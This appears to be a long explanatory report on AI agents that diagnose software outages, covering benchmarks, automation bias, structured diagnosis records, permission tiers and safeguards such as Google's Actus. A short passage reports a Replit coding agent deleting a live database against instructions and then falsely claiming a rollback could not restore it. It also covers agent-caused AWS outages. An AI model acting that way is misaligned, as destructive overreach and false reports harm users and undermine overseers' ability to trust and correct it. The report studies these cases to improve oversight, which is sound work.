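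Even in the training incident, the flag probably wasn't the only cause. The jobs had presumably run with the same flag before the upgrade, so the crash required both the flag and the upgrade. Removing one setting at a time from a crashing job will find a necessary condition like the flag, because the crash stops when that condition is gone. The method fails if two settings can each cause the crash alone, since removing one leaves the other in place.

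A test can also mislead if something unrelated hides the fault. Anthropic describes a bug that made its coding agent, Claude Code, lose the record of its earlier reasoning, so users found it forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the version customers were using. An agent running the same tests could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

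### When the agent caused the incident

Agents that can change a system may have to explain failures they caused. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

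The false claim could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still recoverable. Lemkin's posts are the main record of the conversation. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

The agent also said that it had "panicked", but this is not reliable evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model can produce a plausible but false account of its own behaviour as easily as of a server's, so the commands the agent ran are better evidence. The conversation also doesn't show whether the agent was trying to deceive Lemkin about the rollback or had guessed, but he could test the claim without knowing which.

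TechTarget later compared the Replit case with outages at AWS. According to a Financial Times report summarised in LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), changes made by Kiro's coding agent caused the outages, including one of about 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes with little oversight. Amazon disputed the report and blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can make a harmful change only if its permissions allow it. The Kiro team's investigator uses the same product, but its read-only credentials would have prevented it from making this kind of change.

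### Why company results look better than benchmark scores

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35% of the failures in OpenRCA, and in late November the best model on ITBench-AA scored 56%. Companies often report rates above 90%, but those rates rarely measure the same thing as benchmark scores.

| Reported result | What counted as success | How a false diagnosis could still count |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: over 90% of 61 past incidents | The agent reached a mitigation | The action also relieves problems with other causes |
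| Microsoft: 97% of scored conversations | The result was actionable | It gave the engineer something definite to do |
| Anthropic: 76% of open-ended coding tasks | Claude judged that the agent had clearly succeeded without being corrected | Neither the user nor Claude noticed the mistake |

The shop's false report about the courier would have been actionable, because the engineer would have known from it whom to phone. Successful mitigation is also weak evidence that a diagnosis was right, because Clark and colleagues found that repairs often work even after a wrong diagnosis.

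A useful answer can also get a poor score. If an ITBench-AA incident had one cause, an agent that listed two possible causes, as the Kiro agent did, would get at most half a point. But an engineer woken at 2:46 might be happy to get two possibilities with the evidence for each.

#### Easier tasks

Companies can give their agents the kinds of work that agents do well. Gündüz (2026), in *We Built a Production Debugging Agent That Finds the Right Root Cause*, reports a success rate of 92.4% at HockeyStack, a company with about twenty engineers that makes software for sales teams. Its agent looks for bugs in the company's own application, where an error message often points towards the faulty code. Kwok and colleagues found that an informative error message can reveal the answer. The agent may still save HockeyStack a lot of time, since its engineers were spending two days a week on maintenance.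 But its success rate doesn't show how well an agent would handle a cascading failure across hundreds of services.

#### Repeated incidents

Many incidents resemble earlier ones, and an agent with a good archive should do well on those. Suppose that 70% of a company's incidents are of a familiar kind, and its agent correctly diagnoses 95% of these but only 35% of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate is

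0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.77, or 77%.

The same agent would score 35% on a benchmark made up entirely of unfamiliar incidents. The 77% is a better guide to how much routine work the agent can take over. But engineers often need help most when something new breaks, and the 35% better indicates how the agent will perform then.

The graph did not contain Microsoft's test incidents, but it may well have contained similar ones. That is a fair test for a tool meant to reuse experience, although the result might not carry over to a new service with no incident history.

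#### Local knowledge

Every successful agent described here had help that a general-purpose agent lacks. The Kiro agent had its playbooks, Microsoft's had a year of incident records, and Claude had Palcuie's guide to Anthropic's systems. A two-person SRE team at STCLab built a system to investigate alerts, which had each taken 15 to 20 minutes to check by hand. In an article for CNCF (2026), the team concluded that its runbooks mattered more than the choice of model. A knowledge base also made a large difference on OpenRCA.

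An agent can help maintain this knowledge. *Human-in-the-loop runbook improvement with agentic support automation*, a paper from Amazon, describes a 17-week study of a bot that guided operators through runbooks during 232 production incidents. Afterwards, the bot evaluated the outcome and suggested edits to the runbooks where it had found gaps. The operators still carried out the repairs, so the results can't be credited to the bot alone.

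A company that buys an agent should therefore not expect to match another company's results straight away, because it may first have to write down what its most experienced engineers know.

#### Selective publication

Companies are more likely to publish good results than bad ones. Suppose 40 companies each try an agent that is right 60% of the time. Each checks 20 diagnoses and publishes only if at least 16 were right. About two companies will publish by luck alone, and their readers will conclude that such agents are right at least 80% of the time.

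Most of the companies in this section also sell AI models, AI tools or the cloud services that run them. Some publicity contains no accuracy figures. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), an executive of the start-up NeuBird promotes an agent that acts as incident commander, the person who coordinates the response. The article, part of sponsored coverage of an Amazon conference, describes root causes "delivered in minutes", with no indication of how many are correct.

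Failures sometimes become public. Palcuie and Somarouthu volunteered theirs, which makes their accounts more credible, but a newspaper revealed the AWS outages and a customer revealed the Replit deletion. Nobody knows how many false diagnoses have wasted engineers' time and gone unreported.

The small sample adds further uncertainty. If Microsoft's agent succeeded in 55 of its 61 test incidents (just over 90%), its true success rate on similar incidents could plausibly be between 80% and 95%.

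A company with many incidents could publish much better evidence with a modest amount of work. The Kiro team's agent, for example, has completed thousands of runs. If engineers picked 60 of them at random and established the causes without looking at the agent's diagnoses, they could estimate its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. This would take 60 hours if each incident took an hour. Some causes would remain unknown, and the team should report how many, because leaving those incidents out would make the agent look better than it is.

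## How engineers judge and rely on agent diagnoses

In most companies, an engineer reviews an agent's diagnosis and decides whether to act on it. This review protects customers only if she can tell false diagnoses from correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent finds the right cause in 70% of incidents and an engineer working alone would find it in 60%. She accepts 90% of the agent's correct diagnoses, and whenever she rejects a diagnosis, she investigates the incident herself. If she accepts half of the false diagnoses, she and the agent together find the right cause in about 76% of incidents. If she accepts 90% of the false ones too, they find it in 69%, slightly less than if she had accepted every diagnosis.

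No published experiment appears to measure these acceptance rates for on-call engineers. The evidence comes from a few small studies of engineers, experiments in other jobs, surveys and personal accounts.

### Studies of engineers

*Revelio* (2021) came fairly close to testing how engineers rely on agents' diagnoses, although it predates agents. In its experiment, 20 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers diagnosed six faults in the test application Sock Shop, sometimes using queries that a machine learning model suggested. They had five hours of training first, and *Revelio* randomised the order of the faults and tools. Anyone who gave a wrong answer had to keep going until they found the right one or 30 minutes had passed. This rule makes it easy to measure how much time a tool saves, but it removes the main danger, which is that an on-call engineer accepts a false diagnosis and nobody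 corrects them.

In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) asked six people at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, to judge diagnoses written by agents. Westermo tests its devices every night, and engineers look through the logs when a test fails. Each participant rated four reports on two real failures, then joined a group discussion.

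The participants disagreed widely, with ratings of correctness, usefulness and trust all running from the lowest score to the highest. They most valued the list of relevant log entries, which gave them a place to start even when they rejected the agent's conclusion. They found the agent's stated confidence hard to interpret, and they expected the reports to help more with unfamiliar failures than with familiar ones. Nobody had independently established what caused the two failures, so the study can't show whether the participants were right to trust one report and reject another.

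A third study, *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), compares people with models on one part of the job, reading graphs. It has 750 multiple-choice questions about metrics from 63 real incidents at the monitoring company Datadog. A typical question asks whether two metrics misbehaved together and, if so, which did so first. Four of Datadog's researchers answered 188 of the questions. The two with expertise in monitoring got 72.7% right and the two without it got 69.7%.

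GPT-5 scored 62.7% on all 750 questions, but the people answered only 188 of them. Xie and colleagues also report that GPT-5 got 58 of those 188 wrong, so it got 69% right. That is about as good as the non-experts and less than four points worse than the experts, which is close to a tie given that only four people were tested.

Experts tended to miss fine visual details or misread the instructions, while models lacked knowledge of the systems or invented things. Xie and colleagues calculate that an expert paired with GPT-5 could score 87.2% if somebody always picked the right answer when the two disagreed. If the expert tossed a coin each time instead, the pair would score about 71%, slightly worse than the expert alone. Nobody in the study worked with a model, so it doesn't show how much of the possible gain a real pair would get.

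### When the diagnosis is wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. Anchoring is a related habit of giving too much weight to the first answer one hears.

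All of these could happen with the false report about the fictional shop's courier. The engineer phones the courier, which is an error of commission. The report doesn't mention the halved memory limit, so she never asks about it, which is an error of omission. When the courier says its service is fine, she suspects the network connection to the courier instead of starting afresh, so the diagnosis she has rejected still determines where she looks. One Westermo participant described this effect, saying that if the agent reports that something looks normal, "you might not even think about looking there."

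A case at Amazon shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify automation bias. After several outages of its shopping site, Amazon said that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The extent of AI's role is disputed. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was deleted before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

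Amazon's account fits an error of commission, but Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer had any reason to doubt the advice. Someone who read the wiki directly could have made the same mistake. But they might also have noticed that the page was several years old, whereas an AI tool can turn old information into an answer that sounds current and confident.

#### How often experts give in

Experiments in medicine have measured how wrong advice affects experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The important distinction was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

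The study found automation bias, where an expert abandons a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, in about 7% of cases (38 of 560). An engineer who wants to know how persuasive a false diagnosis is should expect a higher rate, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so no such switch was possible. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

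Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe similar dangers in safety-critical work in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. Reed gives the main figures from their study of nurses in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk for software engineers. Nurses did 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

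If both ranges use the same scale, a wrong prediction hurt nearly twice as much as a right one helped. An aid that was always either very accurate or very misleading would have to be accurate about 64% of the time to break even. The best models on ITBench-AA score below that, though the benchmark's scoring rule is strict.

These comparisons may exaggerate the danger for engineers. A nurse or pathologist in an experiment judges the information provided, while an engineer can run another query, ask a colleague, or reverse a change and see the effect. But the danger could also be greater for engineers, because the pathologists saw only a number, while an agent gives a full explanation that includes real log lines. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's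 answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. Checking whether a logged event caused the outage may take an engineer as long as a new investigation.

Some practitioners think this is already a problem. An article CNCF published about a gathering of senior engineers in Bengaluru argues that an agent working from fragmented information "plausibly fails", and that this kind of error survives review. This opinion is based on a day of conversations, and nobody seems to have counted such errors, but it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the stronger model tends to misread real measurements.

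#### Who is most likely to be misled

How people use a model also seems to matter. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) studied novices debugging machine learning code with ChatGPT. Those who asked for general guidance and followed it mostly did worse than those who had a plan and used ChatGPT to carry it out. They also relied on wrong answers more often. The novices with a plan sometimes ignored good advice. But the novices who could make a plan may already have been better debuggers, so telling a novice to take the lead might not help.

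Experience only partly protects engineers from over-relying on AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experts do it too, especially when a task lies slightly outside their expertise. Reed describes a team that had to fix a service written in Go, a language its members barely knew. They had an AI translate the missing feature from Java, could not properly review the result, and deployed code that caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the original incident last two to three times as long, though he admits he can't prove it.

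On-call engineers often need an agent's help most with the services they know least, which makes its diagnoses hard for them to judge. The shop's engineer, for example, may know checkout thoroughly but have only a rough idea of how delivery-price manages its memory.

### What engineers say and what they do

Surveys suggest that most reliability engineers are willing to take advice from AI. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 418 people in reliability jobs in July and August 2025. Asked "What is your comfort level with AI-generated suggestions during incident response?", 65% said they were somewhat comfortable and 7% very comfortable. The answers varied by rank.

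| Rank | Comfortable with AI suggestions |
|---|---|
| Individual contributors | 64% |
| Team leads | 63% |
| Managers | 75% |
| Directors | 86% |

Directors are probably the least likely of these groups to read an agent's diagnosis during an overnight incident. If they decide how much their company relies on agents, the company may therefore overestimate how much its engineers trust the agents. Catchpoint offers another explanation, that managers may be confident their staff will sort out any problems.

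Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,300 people between October and January about how valuable it would be if AI could do various things. Help with root cause analysis would be valuable to 91% of respondents, though that includes those who answered "somewhat valuable". Respondents could also want a tool that finds root causes without believing that today's tools do. They were more wary of letting AI act by itself, with 15% sceptical compared with 4 or 5% for the other uses.

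*SRE teams take on wider AI oversight in production* (Tarre, 2026) reports that half of the SRE respondents in a survey of 919 IT leaders by the monitoring company Dynatrace use AI tools for automated work on incidents. All three survey sponsors sell monitoring software, so they benefit if AI in operations seems popular. None of the surveys measured whether people check the suggestions they receive. An engineer might be comfortable with an agent because she believes everything it writes or because she verifies every line.

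People may also say they want features that they don't end up using. In the Grafana Labs survey, 95% said it was important for AI to explain its reasoning, for example by showing sources, query logic or confidence levels. But the Westermo engineers, who looked at real reports, found the reasoning steps unnatural and the confidence value unclear. They suggested hiding the reasoning at first and adding direct links to the logs. There were only six of them, compared with 1,300 people in the survey, but a team choosing what to put at the top of a diagnosis should probably give more weight to people who have tried to use one.

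People are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. Morey and colleagues cite a study by the nonprofit METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since that study came out in July 2025, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging how much the tools help.

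Amazon's study of its runbook bot, *Human-in-the-loop runbook improvement with agentic support automation*, is closer to incident response. Its eight on-call engineers praised the bot for helping them resolve problems sooner, and by the end they wanted to keep it. But tickets from automatic alarms stayed open longer in the second phase of the study than in the first, averaging 4.7 days instead of 4.2. The bot may still have saved time, because tickets can stay open for reasons unrelated to diagnosis and the study had no control group. The researchers regret that they couldn't measure the time to diagnosis, which would have been a much better test.

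### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that the more advanced an automated system is, the more it may depend on its human operators. Engineers still cite the paper, and Reed's talk goes through its argument. Designers automate the work they understand, which leaves people with the cases that nobody knew how to automate. People need to know the system well to devise new solutions for those cases, but that knowledge fades without use, and the routine work that kept it fresh is now automated.

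Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of an automated system would be unable to draw on experience of running it by hand, as the first ones can.

Automation can also conceal a growing problem. Reed gives the example of an autopilot that compensates for a faulty rudder until it reaches its limit and switches off, leaving the pilots with a plane that suddenly veers to one side. In the shop, an agent might restart delivery-price every evening for a month before the restarts stop working. The engineer who gets the alert would then face a serious failure without having seen the milder ones.

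Agents could quickly reduce how much practice engineers get. The eight engineers in the Amazon study handled 232 incidents in 17 weeks, an average of 29 each. If an agent had handled the easiest 80%, each engineer would have had about six, nearly all of them hard. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026), which reports on a discussion among practitioners, adds that engineers may join these incidents only after an agent has done the early investigation, and so lack a sense of how the situation developed. Palcuie has also warned that relying too much on AI could weaken engineers' skills.

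The argument is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence about engineers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker skills and reduced vigilance in other kinds of work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices found fewer flaws in written software requirements when they had ChatGPT's support, and those who used it in their first round learned less from the exercise. This suggests that junior engineers who always start from an agent's diagnosis may be slower to learn to diagnose incidents themselves. The study doesn't show whether experienced engineers would lose that ability, and nobody seems to have followed on-call engineers for long enough to find out.

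Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Reed points out that hardly anyone still writes assembly language, the low-level instructions that compilers now produce automatically. Programmers can do without that skill because compilers very rarely make mistakes. Engineers could do without knowing how to diagnose incidents if agents became as dependable, including on new and complicated failures. Current agents are far from that. Bainbridge's argument may matter most during the years when agents are good enough to take over most incidents but not the worst ones.

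### When the agent has the better theory

Engineers also get stuck on false theories without AI, as Cloudflare's did when they suspected an attack. Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026) calls this fixation and argues that the best defence is several people with different perspectives. Sometimes one of them only needs to ask how the team knows the problem isn't something else. An agent could ask that too, and it has no reputation to lose by contradicting a senior colleague.

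ARFBench offers some support for this idea. Both experts got the same 23 questions wrong, so a second expert would not have helped with those, but GPT-5 answered 11 of them correctly.

Two accounts of live incidents are also encouraging. Jones (2025), an engineer at incident.io, watched his company's agent investigate an outage in a system he had largely built. Within minutes, he writes, it identified behaviour and changes he would never have thought about, including automatic retries that were slowing the system's recovery. In Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026), an agent and the on-call engineers separately investigated the same database failure. The agent found the faulty query in 8 minutes. The engineers took 28, mostly because they were working out whether their own latest release was to blame. Both companies sell the agents they describe, and two successes don't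 show how often an agent's alternative theory is a distraction.

Whether an agent breaks a fixation or causes one may depend on when people see its diagnosis. Grafana's engineers had already formed their own theories, which the agent's answer could have challenged. Amazon's bot usually posted its first comment within 36 seconds of a ticket opening, before most engineers would have looked at a graph. Engineers who see a diagnosis that early have no theory of their own for it to correct, and are more likely to fixate on it.

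Researchers could test this with recorded incidents like those in Cloud-OpsBench. One group of engineers would see an agent's diagnosis immediately, another would see it after ten minutes of their own work, and a third would never see it. Some of the diagnoses would be false. If false diagnoses reduced the share of correct answers from 60% to 40%, each group would need about 95 attempts at incidents with false diagnoses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 50 engineers working on six such incidents each. They would also work on incidents the agent diagnosed correctly, so that they didn't learn to reject every diagnosis. The number of engineers should be somewhat higher, because six answers from one engineer provide less information than one answer each from six engineers.

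## How to oversee a diagnosis written by an agent

An engineer who gets a diagnosis as a paragraph of prose has to work out which sentences report measurements and which are guesses. A company can make this easier by having its agent fill in a structured record. Software can check some entries and people can check the rest, and the company can require more certainty for some actions than for others. Researchers have tested a few of these measures, but most are still supported only by argument.

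### What a diagnosis should record

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends that an agent report the steps of its investigation along with its answer. The agent should separate observed facts, each with a source and a time interval, from inferences with a stated uncertainty. It should also list missing observations, because otherwise a component that records a lot of data looks more suspicious than one that records little.

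Here is a confidently worded report on the invented incident from the cache calculation, where a service is overloaded because it has either too few servers or a broken cache.

> The service ran out of capacity at 14:04 because traffic doubled. Processor use reached 97%, and 8% of requests failed. The recommended fix is to add ten servers.

The next table shows the same investigation written as a record. The agent could query the servers but not the cache or the load balancer, which receives users' requests.

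| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observations | Query 1: requests needing full processing rose from 2,000 to 4,000 a second at 14:04. Query 2: processor use rose from 50% to 97% by 14:06. Query 3: errors rose to 8% at 14:06. Query 4: the service was already running its maximum of 20 servers. |
| Inference | The extra requests overloaded the servers (almost certain). |
| Explanation A: capacity shortage (80%) | Users sent twice as many requests. For: most past overloads had this cause. Against: nothing found. |
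| Explanation B: broken cache (20%) | The cache answered fewer requests, leaving more for the servers. For: it would produce the same readings. Against: it was rare in the past. |
| Contributing factor | The limit of 20 servers, under either explanation. |
| Evidence unavailable | The number of requests from users and the cache's hit rate. The agent has no access to either. |
| Test | Count the requests from users. If they stayed at 10,000 a second, A is wrong. If they reached 20,000, B is wrong. |
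| Where the investigation stopped | At the limit of the agent's access. Nobody has asked who chose the limit of 20 servers, or why. |

Normally, users send 10,000 requests a second and the cache answers 80% of them, so 2,000 need full processing. That number would double if users sent 20,000 requests a second, or if the cache answered only 60% of the usual 10,000. Calling the doubling "traffic", as the confident report does, presupposes the first explanation. The record is less satisfying to read, but the engineer can see from it which number would show which explanation is right.

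The last field records where the agent stopped. Zhao and colleagues state their own stopping rule, which defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. Another team might choose a different rule, but it should tell readers what that rule is.

In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of a similar form, in which several agents investigated 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Each hypothesis had to include one causal statement that evidence could disprove, along with predictions, open questions and sources. Agents also had to give evidence against their own hypothesis or state that they had found none. Software checked that each entry followed the format. This is probably more dependable than an instruction in the prompt, since Kim and colleagues'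 written warnings did little to prevent mistakes.

The system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 of the 12 incidents. A single agent with the same model and tools did this in 8, at a median cost of $0.94 per incident compared with $8.69 for the system. The difference of two incidents could be due to chance. The system also differed from the single agent in several ways besides the form, so the test can't show how much the form contributed.

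The evidence is better for keeping observations separate from explanations. In 8 of the 12 incidents, two Volvo engineers both judged that the system's timeline of events at least narrowed the search to the right area. In two of those eight, the timeline was useful even though neither engineer accepted any of the system's hypotheses.

### Checking the record in order

The checks that take the least effort should come first, because the rest may be unnecessary if the diagnosis fails one. Riddell and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar sequence of checks for finding mistakes in transcripts. It first looked for invented evidence, then compared the times of cause and effect, and then assessed whether the proposed mechanism was plausible. They used the sequence for research, and whether it would help an on-call engineer is untested.

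| Check | What software can do | What needs people who know the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the cited data exist? | Rerun each query and compare the results | Decide whether the data mean what the diagnosis claims |
| 2. Does the timing fit? | Compare timestamps | Decide whether the clocks are accurate enough and any delay makes sense |
| 3. Does the path from cause to symptom hold? | Look up each link on a map of the system and search for trouble there | Spot links missing from the map and judge whether the effect was large enough |
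| 4. Would the incident have happened without this factor? | Replay the incident on a test copy, if there is one | Judge the cases nobody can replay and ask colleagues about their decisions |
| 5. Can a safe intervention decide between rivals? | Run the test and stop it if errors rise | Decide whether the test is worth the risk |

Suppose an engineer with wider access checks the cache incident and finds that users were still sending 10,000 requests a second. The confident report then fails the first check. A program that only reran the agent's query might have missed this, because the query does show that something doubled. *GSAR* (2026) describes a more careful method that splits a report into single claims and labels each as grounded, ungrounded, contradicted or complementary. Its automated judge can decline to score a report that has too little evidence.

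Agents can also misinterpret real data. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port and treated the resulting failure as a symptom of the incident. They also found the opposite mistake, in which an agent read a failed component's missing logs as a lack of evidence, although their absence was a clue.

Some signals look abnormal nearly all the time. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examined the bank data in OpenRCA and found two components whose response times counted as too high in 97 to 98% of fault-free periods. One or the other was the root cause in only 7 to 14% of incidents. An agent that blamed either component could cite a real measurement almost every time. Software can easily count how often a signal looks abnormal on ordinary days, and a record should include that figure beside each piece of evidence.

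The engineer now applies the same checks to the broken cache, and finds that its hit rate fell from 80% to 60% at 14:02, two minutes before the load on the servers rose. Because the hit rate fell first, it is unlikely that the overload had kept the cache from filling, which is what happened at Slack.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also requires its agents' theories to explain the whole duration of an incident. This would eliminate many coincidences. Applied too strictly, it would also have ruled out Slack's maintenance as a cause, because the maintenance stopped before the outage did. Asking the agent why the incident continued would be safer than rejecting every cause that ended early.

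The third check needs a measurement for each link, not just a possible path on a map. The effect also has to be large enough to explain the incident. Here the hit rate fell from 80% to 60%, which doubled the servers' load. A fall to 78% would also have been real, well timed and on the right path, but would have raised the load by only 10%.

For the fourth check, the engineer considers the limit of 20 servers. With 30 servers, the doubled load would have used about 67% of their capacity, so a higher limit would probably have prevented the errors. The limit therefore contributed to the incident even though it didn't change that afternoon.

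*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a review protocol that can help people find such factors. Reviewers ask what triggered the incident, what amplified it, what concealed it, and why it happened then and not earlier. In the cache incident, asking what concealed the problem would lead them to find that nobody had set an alert on the hit rate, a fact missing from the agent's record. One team has applied the protocol to 22 incidents, which shows that people can follow it, but not that they find more causes with it than without it.

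Agents also need a rule for keeping symptoms off the list of factors. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* tells them to leave out anything that another factor fully explains. In the online shop, an agent might then leave out checkout's repeated requests, since they began only because delivery-price was failing. It could then miss the setting that makes checkout repeat requests, which was in place before the failure and tripled the load, so the fourth check works better on settings and decisions than on events.

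Here engineers can already tell from the count of users' requests which of the two explanations is right, so the fifth check is unnecessary. If nobody had recorded that count, they could have run a small controlled test with a spare cache. If no safe test had existed either, the cause should have remained undecided in the record.

### Matching permission to consequence

How sure an engineer needs to be depends on what she wants to do. Suppose an action saves *B* minutes of outage if the diagnosis is right and costs *H* minutes if it is wrong. With a probability *p* that the diagnosis is right, the action is worthwhile on average if

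*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a rollback would save 30 minutes if the diagnosis is right and waste 5 if it is wrong. It is worth trying if the diagnosis has more than a 14% chance of being right. A database change that could also save 30 minutes, but would take four and a half hours to undo if the diagnosis is wrong, is worth trying only if that chance is more than 90%.

Sometimes she doesn't need to know the cause to restore service. Given the cache calculation's figures for the two causes, adding servers would work 90% of the time, so she could reasonably add ten before anyone had checked the diagnosis. The diagnosis should be checked before the company commits to paying for them permanently. A company might set its rules for this incident as follows.

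| Action | Harm if the diagnosis is wrong | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Read more data | A little time and money | Read-only access |
| Add ten servers for an hour | A small bill | A plausible explanation and an automatic end |
| Move all traffic to the spare cache | Possibly a second outage | The first three checks, a small trial and an engineer's approval |
| Buy servers or replace the cache | A lasting cost, with the real fault still there | All the checks that are possible, and approval from the service's owner |
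| Publish the review or add it to the agent's archive | People and later agents repeat the mistake | The same checks, a named person who vouches for it, and clearly marked open questions |

A false review can mislead people for years. A company that thinks only about outages might still let an agent publish reviews freely, because publishing one changes nothing in the running system.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal version of such rules. It defines each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it can't bypass, such as approvals and gradual rollouts. Each level also has evidence requirements, spending limits and record-keeping duties. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues present the scheme as their own synthesis and don't count it as evidence.

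Evidence from live systems is scarce. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen gave advice or analysed data supplied to them, six chose their own queries but changed nothing, and only two could make changes. Neither had a controlled test of its results in production. Narya, an older system, had such a test, with fifteen months of results, but it chose from a small set of preventive actions. The audit doesn't include Google's AI Operator, which already repairs minor incidents on its own.

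LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026) draws on an engineer's two years of building diagnostic agents at a large company. It recommends running a new agent in "shadow mode" for at least 30 days, so that it investigates real incidents but only an evaluation team reads the results. Later the agent might restart a minor service at night by itself, but a person should always have to approve a change to firewall rules, however confident the agent is. This advice is sensible, but it comes from experience, not an experiment. A minimum number of incidents would be a better rule than 30 days, because a team with five serious incidents a month would learn very little in that time.

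Companies should be careful about which actions they call reversible. *Agent System Operations* (2026) tested a system that monitors other agents and rolls back their mistakes. The system detected all 72 faulty runs and left all 24 clean ones alone, but its safety score stayed at 50% because some effects had already happened. For example, a program that changes the wrong order can correct it afterward, but the mistaken change still happened.

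An action can also seem to work and then fail. Tian and colleagues give an agent credit for a repair only if the symptom stays away until the benchmark removes the fault, so a restart that helps for only a few minutes gets no credit. Companies could apply the same rule by keeping an incident open for a while after the alert clears.

### Google's safeguards and nightly tests

Google separates the agent that chooses a repair from the system that carries it out. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent can't run its own commands on live systems and must send a request to a control system called Actus. Actus confirms that the request concerns an open incident, looks for conflicting actions and does a dry run, which predicts the effect without changing anything.

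Google also assesses the risk of each action under current conditions. Moving traffic away from a group of servers might be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when regional traffic peaks. If the risk is too high, Actus downgrades the request so that a person must approve it. Engineers can pause every agent's actions at once with a "Red Button". Agents have their own identities, separate from those of their developers, and receive permissions only when they need them. Google has begun labeling past incidents with risk categories that agents can consult before they act.

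These safeguards limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't test its explanation. If an agent mistook a broken cache for a capacity shortage and asked for more servers, the request could pass every check, because adding servers is safe.

Google tests its agents nightly on recent incidents and grades their reasoning separately from the repairs they propose. A language model compares each agent's reasoning and queries with an expert-approved investigation, while fixed rules check that the proposed repair exactly matches the right answer. "Roll back" is not enough, for instance, if the right answer names a particular program and version. Google uses answers verified by experts ("Gold") to calibrate a larger set generated by software ("Silver"). Because the incidents are recent, the tests can show when an agent has become less accurate as Google's systems change.

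The Gold answers probably describe repairs more than causes. When an engineer reports that she has mitigated an incident, Google's software suggests a description of what she did, and she accepts, edits or rejects it. She knows what she did, so she can spot most errors, although automation bias may lead her to accept a description that is slightly wrong. The risk of accepting a wrong description would be greater if Google collected causes in the same way, because she might not know the cause.

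In one controlled comparison, the company found that giving engineers a single AI-written hypothesis, with steps for verifying it, reduced the average time to mitigation by 10%. This is good evidence that read-only help can speed up a response, but it doesn't show how many of the hypotheses were true. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus has stopped a harmful action, so outsiders know that the safeguards are in use but not how well they work.

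### How DACKAR enforces coverage

American nuclear plants must determine the cause of any significant safety problem and act to prevent a repeat. Mandelli and Wang's *Integrating Data and Causal Reasoning to Automate Root Cause Analysis* describes DACKAR, a system from Idaho National Laboratory that makes it hard to close such an investigation too early. Fixed rules score the possible causes. A language model then only turns the scores into prose, so it can't change the ranking.

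DACKAR sorts causes into 12 categories. Six describe what physically happened, such as wear or a loss of cooling. Five describe conditions that contributed, including human error, design flaws and gaps in inspection. The last is organisational weakness, which DACKAR calls the root cause. An investigation must either score at least one hypothesis in each category or document why the category doesn't apply.

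Each score links to its source and calculation. On timing, an abnormal reading that came before the failure starts with a score of 0.90, while one that came afterwards gets 0.10. An analyst can't close the investigation without responding in writing to every warning flag. DACKAR raises a flag if

- nobody has evaluated a required category
- important data are missing or poor
- other records conflict with the leading hypothesis
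- the top two hypotheses score within 0.05 of each other.

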